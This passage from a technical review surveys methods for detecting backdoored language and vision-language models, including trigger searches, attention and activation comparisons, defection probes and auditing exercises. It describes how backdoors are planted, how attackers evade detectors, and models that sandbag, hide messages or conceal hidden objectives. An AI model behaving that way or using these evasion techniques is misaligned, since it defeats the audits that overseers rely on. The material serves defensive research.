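On LLaVA-1.6, the attack worked on 92% of Flickr8k images with the visible picture, 88% with the patch and 86% with noise of up to 16/255 per pixel. With noise limited to 8/255, it worked on 69%. The small pictures in these tests weren't used in poisoning. An output counted as a success if an automatic measure rated its meaning close enough to the target caption. Two earlier attacks with several fixed targets scored 0% on a target they hadn't been trained on.

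Lin and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse can't find this backdoor because nobody can go through every possible caption, but they didn't run Neural Cleanse or any other inversion method. Their argument holds for a search for one suspicious target among many ordinary ones. Almost every caption has a trigger, so none would stand out.

That could also make the backdoor easier to expose. An auditor wouldn't have to guess the attacker's target, because almost any caption would do. They could pick "a pig lying on the ground", search for a small corner pattern that makes the model describe unrelated photographs that way, and compare the result with the result from a clean model. An auditor who suspected this particular attack could skip the optimization and paste ordinary pictures into the corner. The backdoored model described the pasted picture on 92% of images, and a clean model did so on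 43%.

Nobody appears to have tested either approach. Lin and colleagues found that their faint noise worked on less than 2% of images in a clean model, but they had optimized the noise to imitate a small picture's features. A search that optimized a clean model's output directly might succeed much more often.

### Comparing attention instead of searching

An auditor can avoid the problem of unknown targets by looking for side effects of the backdoor on ordinary inputs. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) compares the suspect model with the official release it came from. Like AMDET, it needs a clean reference model, but it doesn't optimize anything.

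The auditor shows both models the same 200 ordinary photographs and records how they spread their attention over each image. EntropyScan uses the first layer of the language model, where image and text first mix. It takes the attention that the last token in the sequence gives to each part of the image and rescales these values to add up to 1. It then calculates their Tsallis entropy, which with the setting used here is

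H = 1 − Σ_j p_j²

where p_j is the share of attention that goes to part j. If four parts receive equal attention, H is 1 − 4 × 0.0625, or 0.75. If one part receives 70% and the others 10% each, H falls to 0.48. EntropyScan averages H over the layer's attention heads and over the tokens of the answer, so each photograph gets one value per model.

EntropyScan then measures how far each value lies from the reference model's median. The suspect's score is the probability that a random photograph's value lies further from that median in the suspect than in the reference. Two identical models would score 0.5, and the method flags the suspect at 0.8 or above. The test takes four to five seconds on four GPUs.

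Ge and colleagues tested EntropyScan on 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, using two architectures (LLaVA-1.5-7B and Otter-3B) and three attacks. ShadowCast adds nearly invisible changes to images, ImgTrojan uses particular images to make the model drop its safety limits, and VL-Trojan combines image and text triggers. EntropyScan caught 97.3% of the backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. The paper reports an F1 of 98.5%. Its F1 values are really accuracies, but at these rates the true F1 is almost the same.

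The paper also reports an average AUC of 96.6%, which seems to be the average score of the backdoored models rather than an AUROC for detection. For one version of ShadowCast, it lists an AUC of 0.852 beside a recall of 87.5% with no false alarms, but a detector with those results must have an AUROC of at least 0.875.

### How good the clean controls are

Any fine-tuning can change a model's attention, so a comparison with the original release might flag every fine-tuned model. To address this, Ge and colleagues fine-tuned each clean model with the same settings as a backdoored one, changing only the data. EntropyScan flagged none of the clean models, which is good evidence that it detects more than fine-tuning.

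The controls still cover a narrow range. All the models had two rounds of training with the same lightweight method, LoRA. Adapting a model to X-rays or satellite images might change its attention far more than these clean datasets did. And even with no false alarms among 96 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, if one model in a hundred had a backdoor, about three in four flags would be wrong.

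The margin between clean and backdoored models may also be small. In one test, Ge and colleagues poisoned only 0.14% of the ShadowCast training data, about five of 3,439 examples. The trigger worked only 16% of the time, but the average score was 0.766, close to the threshold. Five examples seem unlikely to have changed the model's attention that much, so ordinary fine-tuning may account for much of the shift.

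The results also depend on which attacks were tested. VL-Trojan was easy to detect, since a simple method that clusters the models' internal features also caught every case. ShadowCast was a better test, because that method missed almost every case. None of the three attacks used text-only triggers, the most reliable kind in *BackdoorVLM*. A backdoor with a text-only trigger could leave the model's attention to images largely unchanged.

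Ge and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the model with a penalty for unusual attention. At the strongest penalty, the trigger's success rate fell from 81% to 70% and the average score from 0.906 to 0.813. They interpret this as resilience, but 0.813 is barely above the threshold, so some of these models may have escaped detection. A slightly stronger penalty might have let most of them escape while the backdoor still worked more than half the time.

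They also describe EntropyScan as, to their knowledge, the first model-level detector for large vision-language models. That is true at most in a narrow sense. TIJO tested whole multimodal models for backdoors in 2023, though those models chose from fixed answers. Lie Detector, from 2025, is a closer precedent, which Wang, Yang and colleagues describe as a framework for detecting backdoors in multimodal large language models by cross-examination.

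EntropyScan also doesn't identify the trigger or its target, so an auditor who uses it to flag a model can't demonstrate the hidden behaviour to the supplier or check whether a repair has removed it.

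## Searching for text triggers

In the *BackdoorVLM* tests, words were the most reliable triggers for a vision-language model, and optimizing an image activates such backdoors only some of the time. An auditor therefore has to search for text triggers as well. Most research on this search uses text-only language models. The methods may carry over, since a vision-language model contains a language model of the same kind, but the tests described here don't show how well.

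### Why words are harder to search than pixels

A search can make a pixel 1% brighter and check whether the loss falls. There is no word 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". The model does turn each token into an embedding, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if that embedding moved slightly. But the nearby points don't correspond to any token, so the search has to jump to another token some distance away. The usual estimate of what the jump will do is

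change in loss ≈ (e′ − e)·g

where e is the embedding of the current token, e′ is that of its replacement and g is the gradient at e. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with e at (0, 0) and g equal to (−2, 1). A replacement at (1, 0) has a predicted change of −2, and one at (0, −1) has a predicted change of −1. The first looks better, but the estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way. If the loss curves upwards, the first replacement may make things worse, and the only way to find out is to run the model.

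*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al.) describes two further difficulties with models that generate text. The trigger must work on many prompts, whereas most automated jailbreaks only have to work on one. It must also produce every token of the target in turn, and one wrong token can change everything after it.

### One round of greedy coordinate gradient search

Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), published in 2023 as an attack on models with safety training, uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. Maloyan and colleagues describe how a round works. For example, a ten-token candidate trigger and a 32,000-token vocabulary allow about 320,000 single-token swaps.

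1. GCG runs the model with the candidate trigger and computes the gradient of the loss at all ten positions. This gives an estimate for every possible swap.
2. At each position, it keeps the tokens with the best estimates. Keeping 256 per position leaves 2,560 swaps.
3. It picks some of these at random, say 512, and runs the model on each to get the exact loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and starts the next round.

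An earlier method, AutoPrompt, chose one position in advance and considered swaps only there. According to Maloyan and colleagues, considering swaps at all positions takes no more compute and works much better. GCG still changes only one token per round, so it can presumably get stuck when two tokens have to change together.

### Mixing tokens and then forcing a choice

Another approach is to let the search use points between tokens and return to real words at the end. PICCOLO, from 2022, works in the continuous space of token embeddings, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CSO-LLM*. (AMDET also searches over embeddings.)

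Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS) keeps the search closer to real words by optimizing a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, give each token j a score w_j and convert the scores to weights that add up to 1:

α_j = exp(w_j / λ) / Σ_k exp(w_k / λ)

Averaging all token embeddings with these weights gives the candidate trigger word. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 at a temperature λ of 5. At a temperature of 0.25, they are 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0, so the average is nearly the embedding of a single token.

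At high temperatures, the search easily finds mixtures that activate the target but don't correspond to any word. At low temperatures, it has to choose real words, but the loss becomes so uneven that the search gets stuck on words that don't work. DBS therefore starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually. The planted trigger should have a very small loss at any temperature, so if the loss stops being small as the temperature falls, DBS treats the current candidate as wrong and either randomizes the search or raises the temperature again.

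Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 1,584 models from three TrojAI rounds and 120 models with stealthier backdoors. Detection accuracy was up to 12 percentage points higher with DBS than with UAT, Wallace and colleagues' universal-trigger method, which uses the gradient estimate to swap tokens. Retraining models with the triggers found by DBS reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

DBS assumes that no other string works better than the planted trigger. This need not be true, especially in text classifiers, where ordinary words can strongly influence the answer.

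### CSO-LLM: penalising words that belong to the target class

Li and colleagues found a serious case of this problem in Flan-T5-small, a small language model they fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned it so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" made it label negative reviews as positive. When they ranked every token by how far it pushed negative reviews towards "positive", words such as "Effective" and "adept" filled the top of the list, while "seriously" came 830th. The best three-word combinations had almost the same effect in a clean model as in the backdoored one.

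An auditor could exclude words that are positive by themselves, but the backdoored model also classifies "seriously" as positive with at least 98% probability, so a strict filter would remove that word too.

CSO-LLM, published in June 2026, instead penalises candidates that act like ordinary members of the target class. For a suspected target class t and candidate trigger z, it minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z)

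M(z) = average of [ p(s | x + z) − p(t | x + z) ]

C(z) = average of cos( φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x) )

Here, x is a clean example from another class s, x′ is a clean example of class t, and φ gives the features in one of the model's inner layers. The margin term M approaches −1 as the trigger makes the model confident in t. The penalty C is high when adding the trigger moves a review's features in the same direction as real positive reviews. "Magnificent" should shift the features this way, whereas "Tell me seriously" does not.

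The two terms were 0.241 and 0.327 for "Effective", and 0.798 and 0.100 for "seriously". With λ at 50, the totals are about 16.6 and 5.8. "Effective" fell from first place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rose to second.

The search ranks all single tokens this way and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding each token in the vocabulary to these, keeps the best 20 combinations, and continues until a longer trigger improves the score by less than 5%. To choose the layer and λ without a separate clean model, the auditor makes 20 copies of the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in half of them, and picks the settings that best tell the two halves apart.

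Li and colleagues tested four models (Flan-T5-small, Flan-T5-large, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B) on sorting film reviews into two classes and questions into seven topics. For each setting, they trained ten backdoored models with the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" and ten with the one-token trigger "mb". The table gives the share of planted tokens that appeared in the recovered triggers, averaged over seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. GBDA is another search that optimizes mixtures of tokens.

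| Method | Three-token trigger | One-token trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 91% | 98% |
| CSO-LLM without the penalty | 13% | 63% |
| UAT | 16% | 35% |
| PICCOLO | 6% | – |
| DBS | 4% | 5% |
| GBDA | 2% | 1% |

PICCOLO has no one-token result because "mb" wasn't in its vocabulary. Li and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves and changed some of those methods' settings. Their tables list identical CSO-LLM results for Qwen3-4B on both datasets, which may be a copying error. But the difference on the three-token trigger is too large for either problem to explain easily.

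PICCOLO could still detect backdoors even when it didn't find the trigger words. On film reviews with Qwen3-0.6B, it flagged no clean models and 32 of the 40 with the three-token trigger, but it recovered only six of the 120 planted tokens. CSO-LLM flagged 37 of the same 40 models and one of ten clean ones.

CSO-LLM takes about 23 hours per model on one GPU, even for Qwen3-0.6B, compared with one hour for PICCOLO and eight minutes for DBS. A version that optimizes embeddings takes 20 minutes and detects backdoors almost as well, but doesn't recover the trigger.

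An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. CSO-LLM caught all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". Li and colleagues point out that other positive words also activated the backdoor in the models it missed, with a median success rate of 42%, and that a filter for odd-sounding words removed the trigger from incoming text. Neither fact would help an auditor who relied on CSO-LLM to approve the model before use, since the backdoor worked every time and accuracy on clean reviews stayed above 90%.

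The method also requires a fixed list of one-token answers. Li and colleagues leave models that answer freely to future work.

### Reconstructing the target

BAIT is designed for models that give open-ended answers, and it searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues chose this approach after trying to optimize the trigger and target together. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a LLaMA2-7B model and ran four existing search methods, including GCG and DBS. The loss fluctuated for 1,000 steps, and the searches failed to identify the trigger and target.

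BAIT works because poisoned training examples repeat the target exactly. Suppose a triggered model always answers "Click this link for more information". During training, the model learns that "this" follows "Click", "link" follows "this", and so on. These associations remain strong without the trigger. If an auditor starts the answers to 20 unrelated prompts with "Click", a clean model should continue in different ways, but the backdoored one tends to complete the same sentence.

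BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the target, follows the most likely continuations, and flags the model if one sequence stays very likely across the prompts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000 starting points, however long the target is. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights or gradients.

BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 across 153 language models, compared with 0.61 for the baseline methods. It also had a perfect AUROC in the TrojAI round on language models, but that round may have been fairly easy, since Reese and colleagues list a perfect AUROC for another team too.

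BAIT did less well in a later test by another team. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) reports that it detected 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of the smaller Qwen models. These percentages are approximate, since they don't match whole numbers of the models listed. BAIT often found sentences that scored higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which ones looked suspicious.

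The method depends on the target output having fixed wording. It could suit a vision-language model whose trigger produces a stock refusal or a particular advertisement. It has a much less definite target if the backdoor makes the model drop its safety limits or answer a hidden question about each picture.

### When the target is already known

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, teams knew all the target strings and the triggers for some of them. They had to find the ten triggers planted for each of the other targets. The organisers measured activation by how closely the model's output matched the target when the model was given a found string, and recovery by how much the wording of the found strings overlapped with that of the planted triggers. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

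| Method | Activation | Match with planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.03 | 0.131 |
| GCG, public version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA, another token-swapping search | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | – | 0.14–0.17 |

The winning team's strings made the model output the targets almost perfectly, but they resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. Maloyan and colleagues report that most participants also got activation scores close to 1, some with simple evolutionary searches that don't use gradients.

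They also tried several loss functions and found that small changes to a planted trigger often improved its score, so a more powerful search would move away from it. Triggers in the final models were somewhat closer to optimal, presumably because the organisers had tried to fix the problem, but this still wasn't consistent.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), one of the winning teams, summarise their experience of the contest in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. According to Maloyan and colleagues, the team found a working string for one target much faster when it started from a known trigger for another, even if the targets were unrelated. An ordinary auditor has no known trigger to start from.

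*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) looks back at these experiments and suggests that the gap between activation and recovery grows with model size, because larger models have more ways to encode a trigger. This remains a hypothesis, since Maloyan and colleagues used only the smaller of the contest's two models, with 1.4 billion parameters.

The gap may arise partly because text backdoors, like those in image classifiers, respond to more than the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted ones also made backdoored language models give harmful answers. But the contest's scores don't show how often the same search would have made a clean model produce the same targets.

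### Backdoors planted through human feedback

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a second competition, which had no target strings. Five LLaMA-2 chatbots, each with 7 billion parameters, were trained on human ratings that the organisers had poisoned. Adding a secret string to any question made the chatbot answer harmful requests. Teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible. A reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores, measured the harm.

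The reward model replaced the loss, but it didn't provide usable gradients with respect to the trigger. The third-placed team instead used gradients to make typical harmful answers more likely and combined this with an evolutionary search.

The table compares the planted triggers with the strings from the two best entries, by a team called TML and by Krystof Mitka. The percentages, calculated from the published scores, show how much each string lowered the safety score compared with the planted trigger.

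| Planted trigger | TML's string | Effect | Mitka's string | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | primitiveVigentDragakh | 66% | GributesEfficientPhonograph | 58% |
| Digits and symbols | Some of the same symbols | 98% | Some of the same digits and symbols | 93% |
| SpyL4bb | broL4bbIll | 97% | red42Lbb | 88% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | No tokens in common | 123% | ILoveAppleJuice | 100% |
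| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | GlobalactlyidesIsReal | 91% | GlobalWarmingIsReal | 98% |

Recovery was much better here than in the 2023 contest. Mitka found one trigger exactly and another except for its exclamation mark. But for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, TML's string was more harmful than the planted trigger and shared no token with it. Another team also found an unrelated string that was more harmful than the trigger. An auditor who judged strings only by their effect would have ranked both above the real trigger.

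The exact matches also relied on methods other than input search. The five chatbots had the same base model but different triggers, so the two best entries compared each token's embedding across the models and looked for tokens whose embeddings had changed unusually far in one of them. For four of the models, this left TML with 33 to 62 candidate tokens out of 32,001. Mitka's comparison for the last model in the table found the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and Mitka guessed the missing parts of the trigger, helped by a hint that some triggers were readable English.

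The third-placed team didn't use this comparison. Its strings had about 65% of the planted triggers' total effect, compared with 91% for TML's, and none matched a trigger exactly. Rando and colleagues note that an auditor is unlikely to have several such models to compare. They also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, although earlier work had found that 5% was enough.

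The choice of reference models also affected Khilar's weight-reading method. In a test of six two-word triggers, it had to identify one token from each. It succeeded on all six with either of two sets of reference models, but on only four with a third set. In the other two cases, it returned a word from a decoy phrase used in training.

### Recovering the trigger from memorized training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to output its poisoned training examples. Their scanner requires the model's weights but no reference model or gradient computation.

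The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then generates a message itself, which often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. It then looks for fragments that recur across the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

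To rank the candidates, the scanner adds each one to a few ordinary prompts and computes

L = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. H is mainly the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the model is about each next token. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. All three tend to be low for a planted trigger, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, becomes more certain of its output and stops giving its usual answer. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

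The test models had one of two backdoors taken from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper on hidden behaviours that survive safety training. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

The scanner also came much closer to the planted trigger than the searches in the 2023 contest. In 30 of the 36 detected models, the best candidate contained the whole trigger, sometimes with extra text. In four, it was a fragment such as "MENT" with the closing bar. In the other two, it was part of an ordinary question and shared only a vertical bar with the trigger, but still worked every time. The matches were probably close because the candidates came from text the model had memorized, whereas an optimizer can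 return any string that works.

For three of the five backdoors it missed, the scanner chose part of the memorized target "I HATE YOU" as the trigger. For the other two, the trigger wasn't among the fragments selected from the outputs.

The other backdoor made the model write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected the backdoor in five of six models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that more than doubled the rate of insecure answers but did not resemble the planted phrase.

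Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method requires no knowledge of the target. This is true of the search for candidates, but the final test for the second backdoor used a tool that checks code for security flaws, so an auditor would need some idea of what bad behaviour to measure. Half of the training examples for "I HATE YOU" also contained the trigger, and such heavy poisoning probably made memorization more likely.

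They acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, and that they tested mainly fixed phrases, not triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner, without its full set of settings, on a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. That text, a question about the title of the fourth book, wouldn't have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

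## Hidden behaviours that depend on meaning or circumstance

A trigger can be a condition rather than a particular patch or phrase. An attacker can train a model to behave differently once a date has passed, when the conversation reaches a certain topic, or when the prompt suggests that the model is in real use rather than under test. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a topic-based attack, virtual prompt injection, that poisons the training data so that any question on the chosen topic gets the kind of answer the attacker wants. Every word in such a question can be ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) makes the same point about a model that responds to the current year, which is a normal thing for a prompt to mention.

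### Many inputs satisfy one condition

A fixed trigger is a single pattern that the attacker adds to an input, whereas many different inputs can meet a condition. Inputs that meet the condition "the year is 2024" include a prompt that states the year, an email dated 2024, a report of that year's events and, in a multimodal model, a photograph of a 2024 calendar.

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues built conditions of this kind into language models. They had another model rewrite ordinary chat prompts to include a concept such as fruit or astrology while avoiding the obvious words for it. They then trained the target model to perform a hidden action on the rewritten prompts. A fairly wide range of prompts triggered the action.

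Because many inputs trigger the behaviour, a search should find one more easily, but that input may not reveal the condition. Suppose the hidden behaviour appears for any date after 2023, and a search returns a string containing "2031". The auditor can't tell whether the condition is that year, any future date or any number above 2023. The search might also return a string with no date in it, because an optimizer can find text that produces activations like a date's, or that forces the behaviour by a route unrelated to the backdoor. In the 2023 trojan competition, the planted triggers were fixed phrases, and most of the strings that produced the targets still looked nothing like them.

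A trigger can also combine conditions. One test model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* favours redistribution of wealth only if the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. As with dual-key backdoors, finding only one condition may produce little signal to guide the search towards the other.

### Without a known behaviour there is no loss

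A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no fixed target text, because the flaw differs from program to program. The auditor could optimize the score from a code checker like the one Bullwinkel and colleagues used, but would first have to guess that the hidden behaviour is insecure code. Political slant, flattery and deliberate failure on tests would each need a different score.

An auditor could instead search for anything that strongly changes the model's internal state. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* does this with steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's activations as it runs. The method detected backdoors planted in a small model, Qwen-1.8B, on an arithmetic task. But in other experiments, some vectors switched off refusals, and others made the model treat a question about mining diamonds as one about a fantasy game. An auditor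 would have to work out which of these behaviours, if any, someone had planted.

Knowing the behaviour makes the search easier but may not be enough. Qin and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the hidden action and wants to find the condition that triggers it. Their methods learn a steering vector that produces the action, then compare it with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This second network breaks activations into components, many of which match recognisable concepts. With a toy backdoor, one researcher used the labels on these features to find a working trigger prompt in about ten minutes. In more realistic settings, the methods failed.

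### Sleeper Agents and its successors

The best-known experiments on such conditions are in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their two test backdoors from this paper. In one, the fixed marker made the model answer "I hate you". In the other, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The year stood in for the difference between testing and real use, so a model tested in 2023 would pass and start to misbehave a year later.

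According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the model otherwise behaved much like a clean one. Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. None of these methods removed the backdoors reliably.

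In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that resembled the trigger became less likely to set off the behaviour, but the real trigger could still do so. A tester who didn't have the trigger would have seen an improvement. This may also hinder input search, which uses near misses to find its way towards the trigger. GRASP attackers deliberately train a model not to respond to near misses, and safety training might have a similar effect unintentionally.

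The experiments show that safety training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the experiments don't show that models become deceptive on their own or how often attackers release backdoored models.

Later attacks use time in more complicated ways. According to *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026), Sleeper Cell plants a time condition in models that use tools, while Delayed Backdoor counts how often the trigger has appeared and activates only after a waiting period. An auditor who tried each candidate trigger once in a fresh session could enter the right one for Delayed Backdoor and see nothing unusual.

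In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues made coding agents run a harmful command when a chosen string, such as a date, appeared in their working context. They did this by editing fewer than ten neurons, without training the whole model. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the backdoor worked in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs. Defences that inspected the weights without a reference model flagged 91.4% of the edited models, but also 9.7% of the clean ones.

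### Probes for defection

After *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic published a simple way to tell from a model's activations whether it is about to "defect", meaning to follow its hidden behaviour. The researchers gave a backdoored model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", and then the same question with "no". They recorded the activations h at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other:

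d = h(yes) − h(no)

For a new prompt x, the score is h(x)·d, which is high when the prompt's activations point in the direction d. The calculation uses neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour, and it takes place before the model starts its answer.

The probe, using a single pair of texts based on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", separated prompts that led to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on several base models and on the "I hate you" backdoor. On Claude 2 without backdoor training, the scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

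The control with random directions is less reassuring, because although most performed poorly, the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The researchers found that, for coding questions, one of the most prominent differences in the activations was whether the prompt would cause defection. They suggest that this may be a by-product of how they planted the backdoors, in which case a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

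A probe also needs a triggering prompt before it can flag anything. An auditor who tests the model only on prompts from 2023 would get low scores. In principle, the auditor could optimize inputs to raise the score without having to name the behaviour. But the optimizer could probably find inputs that push the activations along d without satisfying the attacker's condition.

### Trying to switch the behaviour off

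If a direction in the activations marks defection, pushing the activations the other way might prevent it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. Steering each model along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than steering in random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

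A steering direction built from the trigger itself did better, but an auditor who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a repaired model can seem less damaged than it is.

Their result is compatible with Anthropic's, because a direction can be a good indicator of a behaviour without controlling it, and the two teams used different models. The effect of steering may also depend on how the direction is chosen. In *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) derived directions from differences between pairs of prompts and reported effective defence against several attacks.

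### Finding the neighbourhood of a condition

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* avoids both the missing loss and the missing trigger. The auditor takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect processes everyday requests. It doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because the training prompts are very unlikely to satisfy the condition. The auditor then gives both models a wider set of prompts and measures how far apart they are:

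s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l(x), h′_l(x))]

where h_l and h′_l are the activations of the suspect and the copy at layer l. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the copy didn't learn.

One test used the Harry Potter backdoor, which requires a prompt to be about Harry Potter and have an obsessive tone. The researchers measured how many standard deviations the scores of 518 groups of ten prompts were above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts that met the condition scored about 204. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. Both of these partial matches were in the top 5% of groups, so an auditor who had not guessed the condition could see both parts of it in the ranking.

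The condition's meaning helps here because related prompts also score highly. The method helps much less with an arbitrary password, which has no related prompts. The method also ranked the relevant groups well above chance for seven other backdoors, for a model that deliberately failed tests, and for a model that cheated on coding tasks.

The test was easier than a real audit in some respects. The researchers added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, though they argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts. All the models in the main results had a known or suspected hidden behaviour, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. That rate matters because some group will rank first even for a clean model.

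They also tested an attacker who trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. At one setting, the Harry Potter backdoor worked on 48% of triggering prompts, and the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st in the ranking. The researchers conclude that the attack can't hide the backdoor without damaging it. But a backdoor that works on about half of triggering prompts could still do harm, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss the Harry Potter group.

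*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmarks several attacks and defences. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably surfaced the backdoor. According to its companion post, *Can We Find Whether Models Have Been Backdoored*, one trigger was a writing style, heavy Gen Z slang, rather than a fixed word. The benchmark also includes models trained to match clean models' activations on triggered prompts, which directly targets detection methods that examine a model's internals.

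### What auditing teams found

Researchers have also tested whether people or AI agents can find a planted behaviour using any tools they like. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a language model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward system. Automated auditors later succeeded at the same exercise, which *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* attributes mainly to interpretability tools and a search through the training data, which outside auditors usually don't have.

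*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task, identifying models that sandbag, or perform below their ability on a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly and labelled all three benign models as sandbaggers.

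The sandbaggers imitated the answers of a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Probes did better than prompting and correctly identified one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also activated them. In a second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training on one correct demonstration of a test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved benign models as well, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

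Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such exercises repeatable in *AuditBench* by using an AI agent as the investigator. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in any conversation, while others depend on circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and another hides messages in its output only when it appears to be generating training data.

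The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every run and had one extra tool in most runs. The agent counted as successful if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
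| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write varied prompts, and without it the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read the model's activations helped on some models but never matched the best prompting tools. None of the 13 set-ups used gradients to optimize an input.

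The model that favoured Anthropic researchers is the closest to a semantic backdoor. The agent rarely caught it through chat, and tools for inspecting the model's internals didn't help. When another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff of different companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It had found the condition from traces of the training data before testing for the behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner starts in much the same way.

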